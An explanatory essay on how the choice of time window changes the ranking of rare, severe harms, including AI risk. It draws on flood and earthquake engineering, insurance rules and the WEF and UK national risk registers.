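# How the choice of time horizon distorts assessments of rare but severe AI harms

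## What a time window does in a risk assessment

A risk assessment lists possible harms and estimates how likely and how damaging each one is, so that people can decide what to guard against first. The likelihood of a harm depends on the period considered. A strong earthquake is very unlikely to hit Tokyo tomorrow but almost certain to hit it within the next thousand years. Assessors therefore choose a period in advance, often two or five years, called the *assessment window*, and ask what could happen within it. For rare and severe harms, including the worst that people fear from artificial intelligence (AI), the length of the window can determine whether a harm ranks near the top or the bottom of the list.

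The World Economic Forum surveys experts every year about a fixed list of global risks. In its *Global Risks Report 2026*, which covers 33 risks, "Adverse outcomes of AI technologies" ranks 30th over the next two years and 5th over the next ten. This is the largest climb of any risk, slightly larger than that of biodiversity loss, which goes from 26th to 2nd.

These ranks are based on average severity ratings, not forecasts. The World Economic Forum asked respondents to rate the "likely impact (severity)" of each risk from 1 to 7, once for a two-year period and once for a ten-year period. Of the respondents, 1,105 rated at least one risk, and none gave a probability. The mean score for AI was 3.50 over two years and 5.28 over ten. The World Economic Forum defined the AI risk very broadly, as any negative consequence of advances in AI, intended or not, for individuals, businesses, ecosystems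 or economies, so a respondent worried about jobs and one worried about catastrophe could both have given it a 6.

The World Economic Forum used to rank risks separately by likelihood and impact. The 2021 edition of its report still had one list of the likeliest risks of the coming decade and another of the most damaging. Weapons of mass destruction were near the top of the impact list but outside the top ten for likelihood, according to the International Institute for Sustainable Development's *WEF Report Identifies Environmental Degradation, Climate Change Among Top Risks*. For the *Global Risks Report 2022* (2022), the Forum rebuilt the survey around severity. It asked people to rank risks by potential damage over ten years, and asked separately when each risk would become a critical threat.

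The World Economic Forum offers two explanations for AI's low rank over two years: respondents see the risks "as still relatively distant", or they treat them as part of more current risks such as armed conflict and misinformation. The second explanation probably carries less weight, because people could file AI harms under misinformation over ten years as easily as over two, and misinformation itself ranks only slightly lower over ten years (4th) than over two (2nd). Earlier editions help in assessing the first explanation. AI ranked 29th over two years and 6th over ten in the World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2024* (2024), and 31st and 6th in its *Global Risks Report 2025* (2025). The two-year window of the 2024 edition has run out, and AI is no nearer the top of the two-year list. Respondents may expect the damage late in the decade, or they may keep moving the expected date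 back as the years pass, and the ranks are consistent with both.

AI ranks higher, at 8th, for the even shorter window of 2026 alone, but the World Economic Forum asked a different question for that window. It asked each person to pick the single risk most likely to cause a material global crisis that year, and 4% of 1,302 respondents, about fifty people, picked AI. This method counts only first choices, so a worried minority can raise the rank of a risk that most people score low. Ranks for different windows are comparable only if the question is the same.

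A longer window can also lower a risk's ranking. Geoeconomic confrontation, the use of measures such as tariffs and sanctions against rivals, falls from 1st over two years to 19th over ten, and economic downturn falls from 11th to 24th. Some of this is unavoidable, since one risk can only rise in a ranking if another falls. But geoeconomic confrontation was also the only risk whose severity score respondents expected to improve, according to the World Economic Forum. That could not happen if they were adding up the harm over the whole period, because the ten years include the first two. For this risk at least, they must have been picturing the severity in a typical later year, or around 2036. For other risks they may well have been thinking of the total. In the 2024 edition, where 33 of 34 scores rose with the longer window, the World Economic Forum attributed the rise to concern about two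 different things, "heightened frequency or intensity".

### Terms

*Severity* here means the damage a harm does if it occurs, however likely it is, measured in deaths, dollars or another unit the assessor chooses. The *hazard rate* is the chance per unit of time that a harm occurs, given that it has not yet occurred. If the harm can recur, the rate applies to the next occurrence, with time measured from the last one. The *window probability* is the chance that the harm occurs at least once within the assessment window.

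Engineers often express a rate as its inverse, the *return period*, which is the average time between events of at least a given size. The US Geological Survey (USGS) notes in *Floods* that the public regularly misunderstands this term. A 100-year flood has a 1% chance of happening in any year, so it can happen two years in a row, and about 10,000 would be expected over a million years. Because of this confusion, USGS hydrologists are moving to the phrase "1-percent annual exceedance probability" to make clear that a flood this year does not make next year any safer.

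A *fat tail* is a distribution of losses in which a few extreme events make up a large share of the total. War deaths follow this pattern, unlike adult heights. *Stationarity* is the assumption that the chances of events of each size do not change over time. It can fail for a river's floods when someone builds a dam or paves over farmland, and USGS scientists then have to re-estimate the flood frequencies. They add that paving usually affects small, frequent floods much more than 25-year or 100-year floods, because in a very large flood the soil is already saturated and sheds water much as concrete would. A change can therefore shift the frequency of common events a lot and that of rare ones only a little. The reverse is also possible, so the trend in minor incidents is an unsafe guide to the trend in disasters.

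Discussions of AI risk confuse several lengths of time, including the assessment window and the observation record. The assessment window is the future period the assessor chooses to consider. The *observation record* is the past period whose events the assessor uses to estimate how often a harm occurs and how bad it is. The lengths of these two periods need not be related. According to USGS, hydrologists need at least ten years of river data to estimate return periods, and they have more confidence in estimates based on thirty years. They can use the same thirty-year record to estimate the chance of a flood next year or over the next fifty years.

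Neither of them is related to the "time horizon" that METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, publishes for each new model. METR's figure is the length of task, measured by how long it would take a person, that a model completes in half of its attempts. A model with a time horizon of ten hours can do some jobs that would take a person ten hours, but the figure doesn't indicate when the model might cause harm. *Task-length measure* is a less confusing name.

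### The chance of at least one event

How does the window probability depend on the window? Patricia Mares Nasarre derives the formula in TU Delft's *Return Period & Design Life*, a chapter for engineering students at the Dutch university. Treat each year as a separate trial. If an event has a return period of T years, its chance in any one year is 1/T, and the chance of getting through that year without it is 1 − 1/T. Provided that the years are independent and the chance stays constant, the chance of getting through H years without it is that number multiplied by itself H times. The window probability is whatever remains:

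window probability = 1 − (1 − 1/T)^H

For a 100-year event this gives 2% in 2 years, 4.9% in 5, 26% in 30 and 63% in 100. There is more than a one-in-three chance that a century will pass without a 100-year flood, because some centuries have two or three and others have none. The table also includes a more common event and a rarer one.

| Return period | 2 years | 5 years | 10 years | 30 years | 100 years |
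|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 19% | 41% | 65% | 96% | over 99.9% |
| 100 years | 2.0% | 4.9% | 9.6% | 26% | 63% |
| 1,000 years | 0.2% | 0.5% | 1.0% | 3.0% | 9.5% |

A council that plans two years ahead and a family with a thirty-year mortgage can live beside the same river and correctly report flood risks of 2% and 26%, even though the yearly risk is the same for both. Designers also use the formula in reverse. In the example from TU Delft, a structure has to stand for 25 years with no more than a 5% chance of failure over that period. Solving for the return period T gives about 488 years, so the designer must build for an event whose return period is almost twenty times the structure's lifetime.

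In every column of the table, the 10-year event is the most likely and the 1,000-year event the least likely. With constant hazard rates, a longer window cannot change the order of harms by probability, but it does reduce the ratios between their probabilities. The 10-year event is about 95 times as likely as the 1,000-year event over two years, and only about ten times as likely over a century.

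### When the window cancels out

Probability alone makes a poor ranking, since it puts a cracked windscreen above a plane crash. The usual remedy is to rank by *expected loss*, the average damage one would see over many repetitions of the same period. If the rate is constant, the expected number of events is the window length multiplied by the rate, and so

expected loss = window length × rate × mean severity

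When two harms are compared over the same window, the window's length multiplies both expected losses equally, so the harm with the larger product of rate and mean severity ranks higher whether the window is two years or two hundred.

Suppose that a company's software has twenty minor failures a year, each costing $1 million, and a 0.5% chance each year of causing a disaster costing $10 billion. The expected annual loss is $20 million from the minor failures and $50 million from the disaster. Over two years the expected losses are $40 million and $100 million, and over ten years they are $200 million and $500 million. The disaster ranks first over both periods, even though there is a 99% chance that it will not happen in the next two years. An assessor who ranks it lower because it probably won't happen before 2029 is no longer ranking by expected loss.

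This is the benchmark for judging any effect of the window. Earthquakes and volcanoes come about as close to it as anything on the Forum's list, since their rate does not rise between 2028 and 2036. The rank of "non-weather related natural disasters" barely changes, from 32nd over two years to 33rd over ten. The scores are not expected losses, so the match is only suggestive.

Multiplying severity by the probability of at least one event in the window, instead of by the expected number of events, can reverse the ranking of two harms when only the window changes. For example, one harm might occur every ten years on average and cost $1 billion each time, while another occurs every thousand years on average and costs $50 billion. The first costs twice as much per year. Over two years, this shortcut also ranks the first higher, at $0.19 billion against $0.10 billion. Over a century, it ranks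 the second higher, at $4.8 billion against $1 billion. The shortcut counts the ten events expected from the first harm over a century as one, so that harm's score stops growing once at least one event is nearly certain.

For a harm that can happen only once, however, the shortcut of multiplying severity by window probability gives the correct expected loss. Human extinction is the obvious example, and a permanent loss of control, in which people can never again correct or stop AI systems that act against their intentions, would be another. The expected loss from such a harm grows in proportion to the window only while the probability is small. At 1% a year, the probability over five years is 4.9%, close to the 5% that simple multiplication gives. Over thirty years it is 26% instead of 30%, and over a hundred it is 63% instead of 100%. At 10% a year, it is 41% instead of 50% after only five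 years. If the annual rate times the number of years is less than a tenth, simple multiplication has a relative error of no more than about 5%. Beyond that, lengthening the window reduces the expected loss from a one-time harm relative to that from harms that can recur, because a one-time harm adds no further loss once it has happened.

Permanent harms are also undercounted if an assessor stops counting damage when the window closes. The benchmark requires severity to include all the damage an event causes, even after the window. If the later damage is left out, a permanent harm that begins in the last month counts as only one month of damage. Stretching the window from two years to ten then multiplies the expected loss from a brief harm by five, because there are five times as many chances for it to begin. It multiplies the expected loss from a permanent harm by about twenty-five, because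 the damage is also counted for five times as long on average. The ranking of the two harms can therefore change with the window even though the hazard rates are constant.

### What lets the window matter

If the bookkeeping is correct and one-time harms are still unlikely, the time window can change a ranking only when some other part of the benchmark fails.

The simplest way a time window can distort an assessment is through a probability cut-off. Suppose an assessor discards every harm with less than a 5% probability of occurring within the window. A 100-year event has a 4.9% probability of occurring within five years and 9.6% within ten, so regardless of its severity, the assessor would discard it under a five-year window and keep it under a ten-year one. Official risk registers sort harms into probability bands, and changing the window can move a harm from one band to another, which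 is less visible than discarding it.

Short records also lead to poor estimates. A ten-year record has a 90% chance of containing no 100-year event, so an assessor who works from it may put the rate at zero, or assume that the mean severity of the small events applies to all events. This kind of mistake distorts the ranking at every window length, but the choice of window affects which record people use, because they tend to look back about as far as they look ahead. Someone asking about the next five years consults the last five. The mistake does the most damage when losses have fat tails, because the missing events then make up most of the loss.

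The cancellation also fails when a hazard grows, because a hazard that rises every year contributes little to a two-year total but may dominate a ten-year one. Respondents who moved AI from 30th to 5th presumably expected something like this.

The remaining condition is about the unit used to measure exposure. In the benchmark, risk accumulates with time, as it does for a house on a flood plain. A fault in an AI system may instead have a fixed chance of causing harm each time the system is used. If use then increases tenfold, so does the expected number of harmful events per year, and an annual rate that was accurate when it was estimated will be too low for the rest of the window.

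## How engineers estimate floods and earthquakes rarer than their records

Engineers who design dams and nuclear plants have to prepare for events larger than any on record. A regulator may ask for protection against a 1,000-year flood on a river with only fifty years of measurements. Flood engineers use *extreme-value analysis*, a branch of statistics that uses the largest recorded events to estimate how often still larger ones occur. Earthquake engineers have fewer large events to work from, so they add up the hazard from individual faults instead. Both fields must also decide how rare an event to prepare for, which depends only partly on the length of the assessment window.

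### From a flood record to a return level

Analysts first choose which measurements count as extreme. *Statistical regionalization for estimation of extreme river discharges* (Asadi, Engelke and Davison, 2016) describes the two main methods. One takes the highest flow of each year, so fifty years of data yield fifty numbers. The other takes every flow above a high threshold, so it keeps the second large flood of a wet year and omits a dry year's highest flow if that flow is below the threshold.

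The analyst then fits a curve to these numbers. For yearly maxima the usual choice is the *generalized extreme value (GEV) distribution*, for a reason similar to the one that makes the bell curve so common. Averages of many measurements tend towards a bell curve, almost regardless of how the individual measurements vary. The largest of many measurements, suitably rescaled, can only tend towards a GEV distribution, if it settles down at all. The chance that a year's highest flow is no greater than x is

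G(x) = exp{ −[1 + ξ(x − μ)/σ]^(−1/ξ) }

The location μ is roughly the size of an ordinary year's maximum, and the scale σ measures how much the maxima vary. The shape ξ controls how quickly the chance of a flood falls as its size increases. If ξ is negative, there is a size that no flood can exceed. If ξ is zero, the chance falls exponentially, and if ξ is positive, it falls more slowly, as a power of the size. When ξ is positive, the *tail index* is 1/ξ. A shape of 0.2 gives a tail index of 5, so each doubling of flood size far out in the tail divides the chance by 2^5, or 32. A shape of 0.5 gives a tail index of 2, so each doubling there divides the chance by only 4.

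For flows above a threshold u, analysts use the *generalized Pareto distribution*, which has the same shape parameter:

chance that a flow above u exceeds it by more than y = (1 + ξy/σ_u)^(−1/ξ)

Here σ_u is a scale that depends on the threshold. The threshold method usually gives more precise estimates because it uses more of the large events (Barlow, Sherlock and Tawn, 2019, *Inference for extreme values under threshold-based stopping rules*), but the estimates can depend on the analyst's choice of threshold.

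The last step is to read off the *return level*, the event size that nature reaches or exceeds once per return period on average. For a return period of T years, setting G(x) equal to 1 − 1/T and solving for x gives

x_T = μ + (σ/ξ) × { [−ln(1 − 1/T)]^(−ξ) − 1 }

With the threshold method, if an average of λ flows a year exceed the threshold, the equivalent formula is x_T = u + (σ_u/ξ) × [(λT)^ξ − 1]. Neither formula limits T to the length of the record, so an analyst can calculate a 10,000-year flood from fifty numbers as easily as a 10-year flood. An estimate therefore means little without its margin of error.

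### Stretching fifty years of data to a 500-year flood

Suppose a GEV fit to fifty yearly maxima gives a location of 300 cubic metres per second, a scale of 100 and a shape of 0.2. For a 500-year flood, −ln(1 − 1/500) is 0.002002, which raised to the power −0.2 is 3.465. The return level is therefore 300 + (100/0.2) × (3.465 − 1), or about 1,530 cubic metres per second. The table compares it with two more frequent floods. The intervals come from the standard large-sample formula for the fit's errors, applied to the logarithm of the flow so that they extend further above the estimate than below it.

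| Return period | Estimated flood (m³/s) | 95% confidence interval (m³/s) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 580 | 480 to 710 |
| 100 years | 1,050 | 670 to 1,650 |
| 500 years | 1,530 | 770 to 3,030 |

The top of the interval for the 500-year flood is almost four times the bottom, and most of that spread comes from the shape parameter. Fifty years of data narrow the shape only to between about −0.02 and 0.42. At the low end, flood size has an upper limit, and at the high end, the flood distribution has a very fat tail. Moving the shape from the low end to the high end, with the location and scale fixed, raises the estimated 500-year flood from about 880 to 3,300.

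A single new flood can have a similar effect. Barlow and colleagues analysed the highest flow in each year from 1968 to 2015 on the River Lune in north-west England. In December 2015 the river reached 1,740 cubic metres per second, the highest flow recorded on any river in the UK. That was above the 1,000-year level estimated from the data up to 2014. When they added the 2015 flood to the data and refitted the curve, they estimated it to be roughly a 200-year event.

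A jump like this may be a justified correction. A flood in January 1995 had also pushed the estimates up, and they stayed near the new level in later years, which suggests that the earlier ones had been too low. However, the timing of such studies introduces a bias. Flood agencies tend to commission a new analysis just after a disaster, so the record tends to end with an unusually large flood. Barlow and colleagues found that an analysis that ignores this would lead to substantial over-design on the Lune. Leaving out the flood that prompted the analysis would probably make the estimates too low, and it would discard the most informative observation. Barlow and colleagues recommend keeping that flood and correcting for the timing.

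These intervals are also valid only if the analyst has picked the right family of curves. *Application of At-Site Peak-Streamflow Frequency Analyses for Very Low Annual Exceedance Probabilities* (Asquith, Kiang and Cohn, 2017), written for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, fitted several families to about a century of yearly peaks from the Raritan River in New Jersey. Most fitted the observed floods about equally well but gave increasingly different estimates for rarer floods. For floods with an annual chance below about one in 1,000, the choice of family generally added more uncertainty than the limited number of observations did. One of the fitted curves, a generalized Pareto distribution, had an upper limit below the two largest floods on record. (It was fitted to yearly peaks instead of excesses over a threshold, so its failure doesn't count against the threshold method.) Standard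 tests of fit are of limited help in choosing a family for rare floods, because they mostly check the middle of the curve.

### Getting more out of a short record

Using more data from each year can narrow the intervals a great deal. *Automated, Efficient, and Practical Extreme Value Analysis with Environmental Applications* (2016) used the ten highest sea levels of each year at Lowestoft, on England's east coast, instead of only the highest, which shrank the interval for the 250-year level by more than two-thirds. *Automated Selection of r for the r Largest Order Statistics Approach* (2016) did a similar analysis with the 33 highest levels of each year, and the interval for the 100-year level shrank by about four-fifths. The extra data mainly ruled out the highest estimates, lowering the top of that interval by more than a quarter while moving the bottom by less than 3%.

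Smaller events help engineers estimate larger ones only if the same process produces both. Asquith and colleagues noted that the five largest floods in the Raritan record all came from tropical cyclones in late summer. Some of the smaller floods seem to have come from tropical storms too. If ordinary rain causes most of a river's small floods, engineers learn little about hurricane floods by recording more of them.

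Hydrologists also borrow data from other rivers. Asadi and colleagues combined records from 68 measuring stations in the Swiss part of the Rhine basin, grouping rivers by features such as the size and altitude of the land that drains into them. Pooling reduces uncertainty if the rivers in a group really are alike. Imprecise evidence can also be useful. The US federal guidelines, USGS's *Guidelines for determining flood flow frequency*, have a method for including floods whose size investigators know only to within a range.

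### Window and probability together set how far to look

USGS uses probabilities over 50 years for its earthquake maps and converts them into return periods. Shaking with a 10% chance of occurring at least once in 50 years has a return period of 475 years, and shaking with a 2% chance has a return period of 2,475 years. A 10% chance in 250 years gives a return period of 2,373 years, so USGS treats a map for 10% in 250 years as practically the same as one for 2% in 50 years, although the window is five times as long.

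Even a very short window can cover very rare events. Under the European Union's Solvency II rules, an insurer must hold enough capital to survive the coming year with 99.5% probability. By the same formula that TU Delft uses for structures, the remaining 0.5% corresponds to a loss expected once every 200 years on average. The 5% cut-off from the previous section covers only much more frequent events, even with longer windows.

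| Assessment window | Chance of exceedance in the window | Return period |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 5% | 39 years |
| 5 years | 5% | 98 years |
| 1 year | 0.5% | 200 years |
| 50 years | 10% | 475 years |
| 50 years | 2% | 2,475 years |

The insurer's one-year window extends to events about five times as rare as those covered by a two-year window with a 5% cut-off. An assessor limited to two years could even match the 2,475-year level by asking what size of harm has a 0.08% chance of being exceeded in that time. A short window is therefore harmless if the hazard rate is steady and the probability is small enough.

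The insurance rule sets the probability, but an insurer with thirty years of claims still has to extrapolate to a 200-year loss, with intervals like those above. The rule also doesn't account for how far a loss goes beyond the 200-year level, so two insurers can need the same capital even if a larger loss would leave one short by a million euros and the other by a billion.

### How the return period changed the comparison of Memphis and San Francisco

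The choice of return period had practical consequences when American code writers changed it for earthquakes in 1997. How seismologists estimate shaking helps explain why. A city may not have had a destructive earthquake since people began measuring ground motion, so seismologists cannot simply fit a curve to yearly maxima. Instead, USGS analysts list possible earthquakes near the city and estimate how often each one occurs. They multiply each earthquake's yearly rate by the estimated chance that it would cause shaking in the city above a given level. The sum is the yearly rate at which shaking exceeds that level. Repeating the calculation for other levels produces a *hazard curve*.

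USGS's *Sample Hazard Curves* (1996) shows that hazard curves in the central and eastern United States generally have a different slope from those in the west. In *Comments on Design Earthquake Specified in the 1997 NEHRP Provisions*, Hwang took peak ground accelerations on firm rock for two cities from the national maps, in units of g (the acceleration due to gravity).

| Return period | Memphis | San Francisco | Memphis as a share of San Francisco |
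|---|---|---|---|
| 500 years | 0.12g | 0.51g | 24% |
| 2,500 years | 0.65g | 0.80g | 81% |

Moving from the 500-year to the 2,500-year level increases the shaking by a little over half in San Francisco and more than fivefold in Memphis. San Francisco has frequent earthquakes, so 500 years is long enough to include strong shaking there. The main threat to Memphis is the New Madrid fault zone, which produced a series of very large earthquakes in 1811 and 1812 and has been fairly quiet since. The 1996 maps assumed that a magnitude 8 earthquake struck there about once every 1,000 years. An event that rare cannot by itself determine the 500-year level, however much damage it would do.

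*Comment on "How Can Seismic Hazard around the New Madrid Seismic Zone …"* (Wang, Shi and Kiefer, 2005) describes a simplified case in which one large earthquake occurs every 500 years, 40 kilometres from a site. Almost every such earthquake would produce shaking of at least 0.05g at the site, so that is the 500-year level. Half would exceed 0.36g, making that the 1,000-year level, and one in five would exceed 0.59g, the 2,500-year level. The estimated shaking grows more than tenfold between the 500-year and 2,500-year levels even though the earthquake is the same.

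Before 1997, the national model provisions for earthquake design were loosely based on shaking with a 10% chance of being exceeded in 50 years. That probability gave values close to those already used in California in the 1970s, but USGS found that the values it gave in the east were too low for useful design. The code writers switched to a 2% chance in 50 years after commenters said the old level did not protect the central and eastern states well enough, according to Luco, Ellingwood and colleagues (2007) in *Risk-Targeted versus Current Seismic Design Maps for the Conterminous United States*.

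Two other rules reduced the effect of the change, particularly in California. Designers could use two-thirds of the mapped shaking, because the code writers judged that a building designed to the code could withstand at least 1.5 times its design shaking without collapsing. Near well-known active faults, mostly in coastal California, the code writers also capped the mapped values at the shaking those faults were expected to produce. The rules reduced the effect less in Memphis, where Hwang calculated that design shaking rose from 0.2g to 0.33g, an increase of 65%.

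This is consistent with the earlier result that a longer window cannot reorder harms by probability when hazard rates are constant. That result applies to a fixed level of shaking. If San Francisco is more likely than Memphis to exceed 0.3g in one year, it is also more likely to do so in fifty. The code instead fixes a probability and compares the levels of shaking. If two hazard curves cross, the place with the stronger shaking at one return period has the weaker shaking at another. In Hwang's table, Memphis has weaker shaking than San Francisco at both return periods, so the gap only narrows. But in 2004 Arthur Frankel of USGS found a crossing for the area around New Madrid, where peak ground acceleration could be higher than in San Francisco at annual chances below one in 500. The curves for two AI harms could also cross if one causes frequent moderate losses and the other causes rare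 enormous ones.

### Should Memphis pay for California's level of protection?

Critics objected that Memphis would have to pay for protection similar to California's against earthquakes that most of its buildings would never experience. Hwang added that nobody could estimate 2,500-year shaking in the region with much confidence. Researchers disagreed about where the fault ended, whether its largest earthquakes were closer to magnitude 7 or 8, and how often they occurred. Hwang also thought that an annual collapse risk of one in 1,000 was acceptable for ordinary buildings, so he saw no need for the code to use an earthquake rarer than that. He preferred to design for a more frequent earthquake and make buildings ductile, so that they would bend in a larger one without collapsing.

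In 2008, Joseph Tomasello, a Memphis engineer, estimated on a USGS mailing list that California's programme to strengthen or replace its hospitals could cost $110 billion, against about $7.6 billion in expected earthquake damage to them over fifty years. He asked how the benefits could justify the costs around New Madrid if they did not in California. His comparison left out the value of saving lives and of having hospitals that work after an earthquake, which are the main reasons for strengthening them. But he was right to ask for a comparison of costs and benefits, which a return period cannot provide.

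In *The balance* (2008), Frankel replied to Tomasello that Memphis had already weakened its building code. The city now allowed non-essential ten-storey buildings to have 45% less earthquake resistance than the code had required until 2005, well below what they would need for the typical shaking expected in a repeat of the 1811–12 earthquakes. In *Characterizing Earthquake Hazard of the New Madrid Region* (2010), Frankel set out the physical evidence for the hazard. Traces of liquefied soil show that similar series of large earthquakes struck around the years 900 and 1450. Seismic waves also lose less energy in the rock of the central United States than in California's, so an earthquake of the same magnitude shakes a wider area. USGS put the chance of a magnitude 7.3–8.0 earthquake in the next fifty years at 7–10%.

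By then some researchers had used satellite measurements to argue that the ground around the fault was barely moving. Most of the experts USGS consulted thought that evidence of large earthquakes over the past 4,000 years outweighed ten to fifteen years of satellite data. The longer record is the better guide if the fault still behaves as it used to, but it cannot rule out that the fault has been shutting down, as the satellite data might indicate.

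Wang and colleagues argued that the high values for New Madrid came largely from uncertainty about the shaking itself. For a magnitude 7.7 earthquake 15 kilometres away, five models gave typical accelerations from 0.69g to 1.20g. For a comparable earthquake near San Francisco, four models ranged only from 0.30g to 0.38g. A wider spread of possible outcomes raises the estimated chance of very strong shaking, so the hazard curve should be higher at low probabilities. But a city that spends heavily because of the curve should know that, with so much uncertainty, new measurements could lower it a lot.

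Buildings designed for shaking with the same chance of being exceeded were not equally safe. Luco and colleagues compared a site in the San Francisco Bay Area with one near Memphis, using a measure of how strongly short buildings respond to shaking. The mapped values were similar, 1.38g and 1.29g, and each had a 2% chance of being exceeded in 50 years. But a building designed to the code had a 1.1% chance of collapsing within 50 years in the Bay Area and a 0.7% chance near Memphis. The risk differed because buildings vary in strength and some collapse in shaking below the mapped level, and such moderate shaking is more common in the Bay Area.

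To fix this, they used the whole hazard curve. For each level of shaking, they combined the chance of exceeding it with the chance that a building's strength was just at that level, then added up the results. They adjusted the mapped shaking until the collapse risk was 1% in 50 years at both sites. The Bay Area value rose slightly, to 1.44g, and the Memphis value fell by about a fifth, to 1.04g. The national provisions adopted this approach in 2009. Frankel converted the resulting design accelerations to ground motion, getting 0.33g for Memphis and 0.44g for San Francisco.

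The new target is an annual collapse risk of about one in 5,000, five times stricter than the level Hwang considered acceptable. It therefore answered the complaint about unequal treatment but left open how much safety was worth paying for. Paret, Searer and colleagues (2020), in *Resetting the Economics of Seismic Strengthening in Areas of Lower Seismicity*, still find the result irrational. They calculate that the required design shaking has a return period of about 380 years in Oakland, where the Californian cap applies, but 960 years in Memphis and 1,270 in New York. Equal collapse risk requires different return periods when hazard curves have different shapes, so the differences are not unfair in themselves. But the cap leaves some Californian buildings with a higher collapse risk than the target. The same collapse risk can also be cheap to achieve in one city and expensive in another,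 so their argument for weighing the costs still holds.

### Which steps carry over to AI

Choosing how rare an event to assess requires no data. An AI assessor with a two-year window can ask what level of harm has a 0.1% chance of being exceeded, which at current hazard rates means a 2,000-year event. AI assessors can also use a plausibility check from USGS. An event with a 95% chance of occurring in a given period should happen about three times per period on average, and if the historical record does not show this, the probability may not be credible. Someone who gives a certain kind of AI accident a 95% chance within five years is implying about one every twenty months. If such accidents can recur at a steady rate, anyone can compare that frequency with the incident record.

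Fitting a curve to past losses is much harder. The flood methods assume that the process is stationary and that each year's maximum is independent of the others. Hydrologists can often defend both assumptions for an undisturbed river, but AI developers replace their models and find new uses for them every year. People have used chatbots on a mass scale only since late 2022, which gives four yearly maxima for estimating the three parameters of a GEV distribution. Even ten years would be too few. In the worked flood example, cutting the record from fifty years to ten widens the 95% interval for the 500-year flood to roughly 330 to 7,100 cubic metres per second. The lower end is close to the highest flow of an ordinary year in that example, about 340, and the formula is unreliable with so few data.

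Hydrologists' methods for getting more information from a short record also have weaknesses when applied to AI. Pooling records from different companies, as hydrologists do with similar rivers, adds less information than it seems to when many of the companies use the same underlying model, because one fault can affect them all at once. Adding minor incidents helps only if they have the same causes as catastrophic ones. Researchers can learn little about loss of control from a hundred cases of bad chatbot advice, just as they can learn little about hurricanes from ordinary rain. Extreme-value methods are more promising for the behaviour of a single model, because researchers can sample its outputs many times under fixed conditions.

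The earthquake method is a better fit for the worst AI harms because it does not need a record of yearly losses. An assessor can list the ways a disaster could happen, estimate the rate of each and the chance that it would cause more than a given loss, and add up the results. Following Luco and colleagues, the assessor can also include the chance that safeguards fail at each level of severity, which developers can partly measure by testing the safeguards. The rates are the weak point. At New Madrid they come from traces of three series of large earthquakes, and experts still disagreed about them. A permanent loss of control has no past cases, so its rates have to come from reasoning and expert judgement. An assessor should therefore report a range for each rate and check whether the ranking of harms stays the same across that range.

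## Probability bands and cut-offs in official risk registers

Governments keep lists of possible disasters so that emergency services, councils and companies know what to prepare for. The British list is the National Risk Register, the public version of the classified National Security Risk Assessment. The current edition, the UK Government's *National Risk Register 2026*, came out in July 2026 and has 95 entries, including heatwaves, pandemics and attacks on satellites. Officials plot likelihood against impact on a single chart, but they assess some risks over two years and others over five.

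### Two windows on one chart

Each entry describes a *reasonable worst-case scenario*, the worst plausible version of a risk "after excluding highly unlikely extremes", according to the UK Government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026). In the pandemic scenario, for example, an unknown pathogen makes up to half the population ill. Officials estimate the chance of each scenario happening within five years for accidents and natural hazards, but within two years for malicious acts such as cyberattacks, because malicious threats "can change much more quickly". They put each estimate in one of five bands. The last two columns of the table convert the bands into chances per year, assuming that the chance stays constant throughout the two or five years.

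| Band | Chance within the window | Chance per year, malicious (2-year window) | Chance per year, non-malicious (5-year window) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | under 0.2% | under 0.10% | under 0.04% |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | 0.10–0.50% | 0.04–0.20% |
| 3 | 1–5% | 0.50–2.5% | 0.20–1.0% |
| 4 | 5–25% | 2.5–13% | 1.0–5.6% |
| 5 | over 25% | over 13% | over 5.6% |

Suppose that a cyberattack and an industrial accident are equally likely, each with a 2% chance of happening in any year. The attack has a 4.0% chance of happening within two years, which puts it in band 3. The accident has a 9.6% chance of happening within five years, which puts it in band 4. The Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology* (2023) explains that each band represents a likelihood about five times that of the band below, so someone reading the chart would conclude that the accident is several times as likely as the attack.

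An accident and an attack with the same annual probability sometimes get the same score. At 1% a year, both fall in band 3, because the chance is 4.9% over the five years used for accidents and 2.0% over the two years used for attacks. The scores never differ by more than one band, because one window is 2.5 times as long as the other and each band spans a fivefold range of probability. But for annual chances between 0.04% and 13%, the accident scores one band higher over about three-fifths of the range, measured on the register's logarithmic scale.

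The mismatch affects real entries. The UK Government gives a pandemic caused by an unknown pathogen a 5–25% chance. It also gives 5–25% to a cyberattack that makes a water company lose control of its systems, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings*. At the bottom of that band, the pandemic has a 1.0% chance per year and the cyberattack 2.5%. (The verbal labels don't help. Officials describe a 5–25% likelihood as "high" for the pandemic and "highly unlikely" for cyberattacks.)

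The Cabinet Office, which runs the register, said in 2023 that it used the same five-point scale for both kinds of risk to allow "like-for-like comparison". The scale doesn't allow this, because one kind is assessed over two years and the other over five. Officials may well be right that they cannot see more than two years into the plans of terrorists and hostile states, but they could keep the two-year estimate and publish yearly equivalents of both estimates side by side.

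The House of Lords committee report *Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2021) warned that likelihood estimates could be uncertain by a factor of ten or more, particularly for malicious risks. That is enough to span two or three of today's bands. The shorter window changes an attack's score by only a factor of 2.5, so it is not the main source of error for any single attack. But it can only lower an attack's score relative to an accident's, whereas an uncertain estimate can be too high or too low. The error from the window is also much easier to fix.

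### What the worst-case scenarios leave out

In Britain, a department chooses a scenario, which fixes the size of the disaster, and officials then estimate its probability. The House of Lords committee described the choice of scenario as a subjective judgement, with the scenario falling somewhere between the most likely outcome and the worst possible one. Flood engineers work in the opposite direction, choosing a probability first and then estimating the size of the flood.

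A risk's place on the chart therefore depends partly on which version of it the department picked. For a power failure, officials might describe a blackout in one city with a 6% chance within five years, or a national blackout with a 0.5% chance. The first would go in band 4 with a modest impact score and the second in band 2 with a very high one. The Cabinet Office can include extra scenarios for the same risk when the impacts would differ substantially, and the 2026 register has separate entries for different kinds of power outage and flood. But these extra scenarios only cover versions that officials consider plausible enough to write down.

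It makes sense for planners to leave out the extremes, because no council can afford to prepare for the worst imaginable version of every disaster. But the omission can seriously distort a ranking by expected loss. Suppose that 99 out of 100 attacks of some kind do about as much damage as the planning scenario, and one does a thousand times as much. That one attack accounts for about ten times as much expected loss as the other 99 together, and an assessor who works only from the scenario would miss it.

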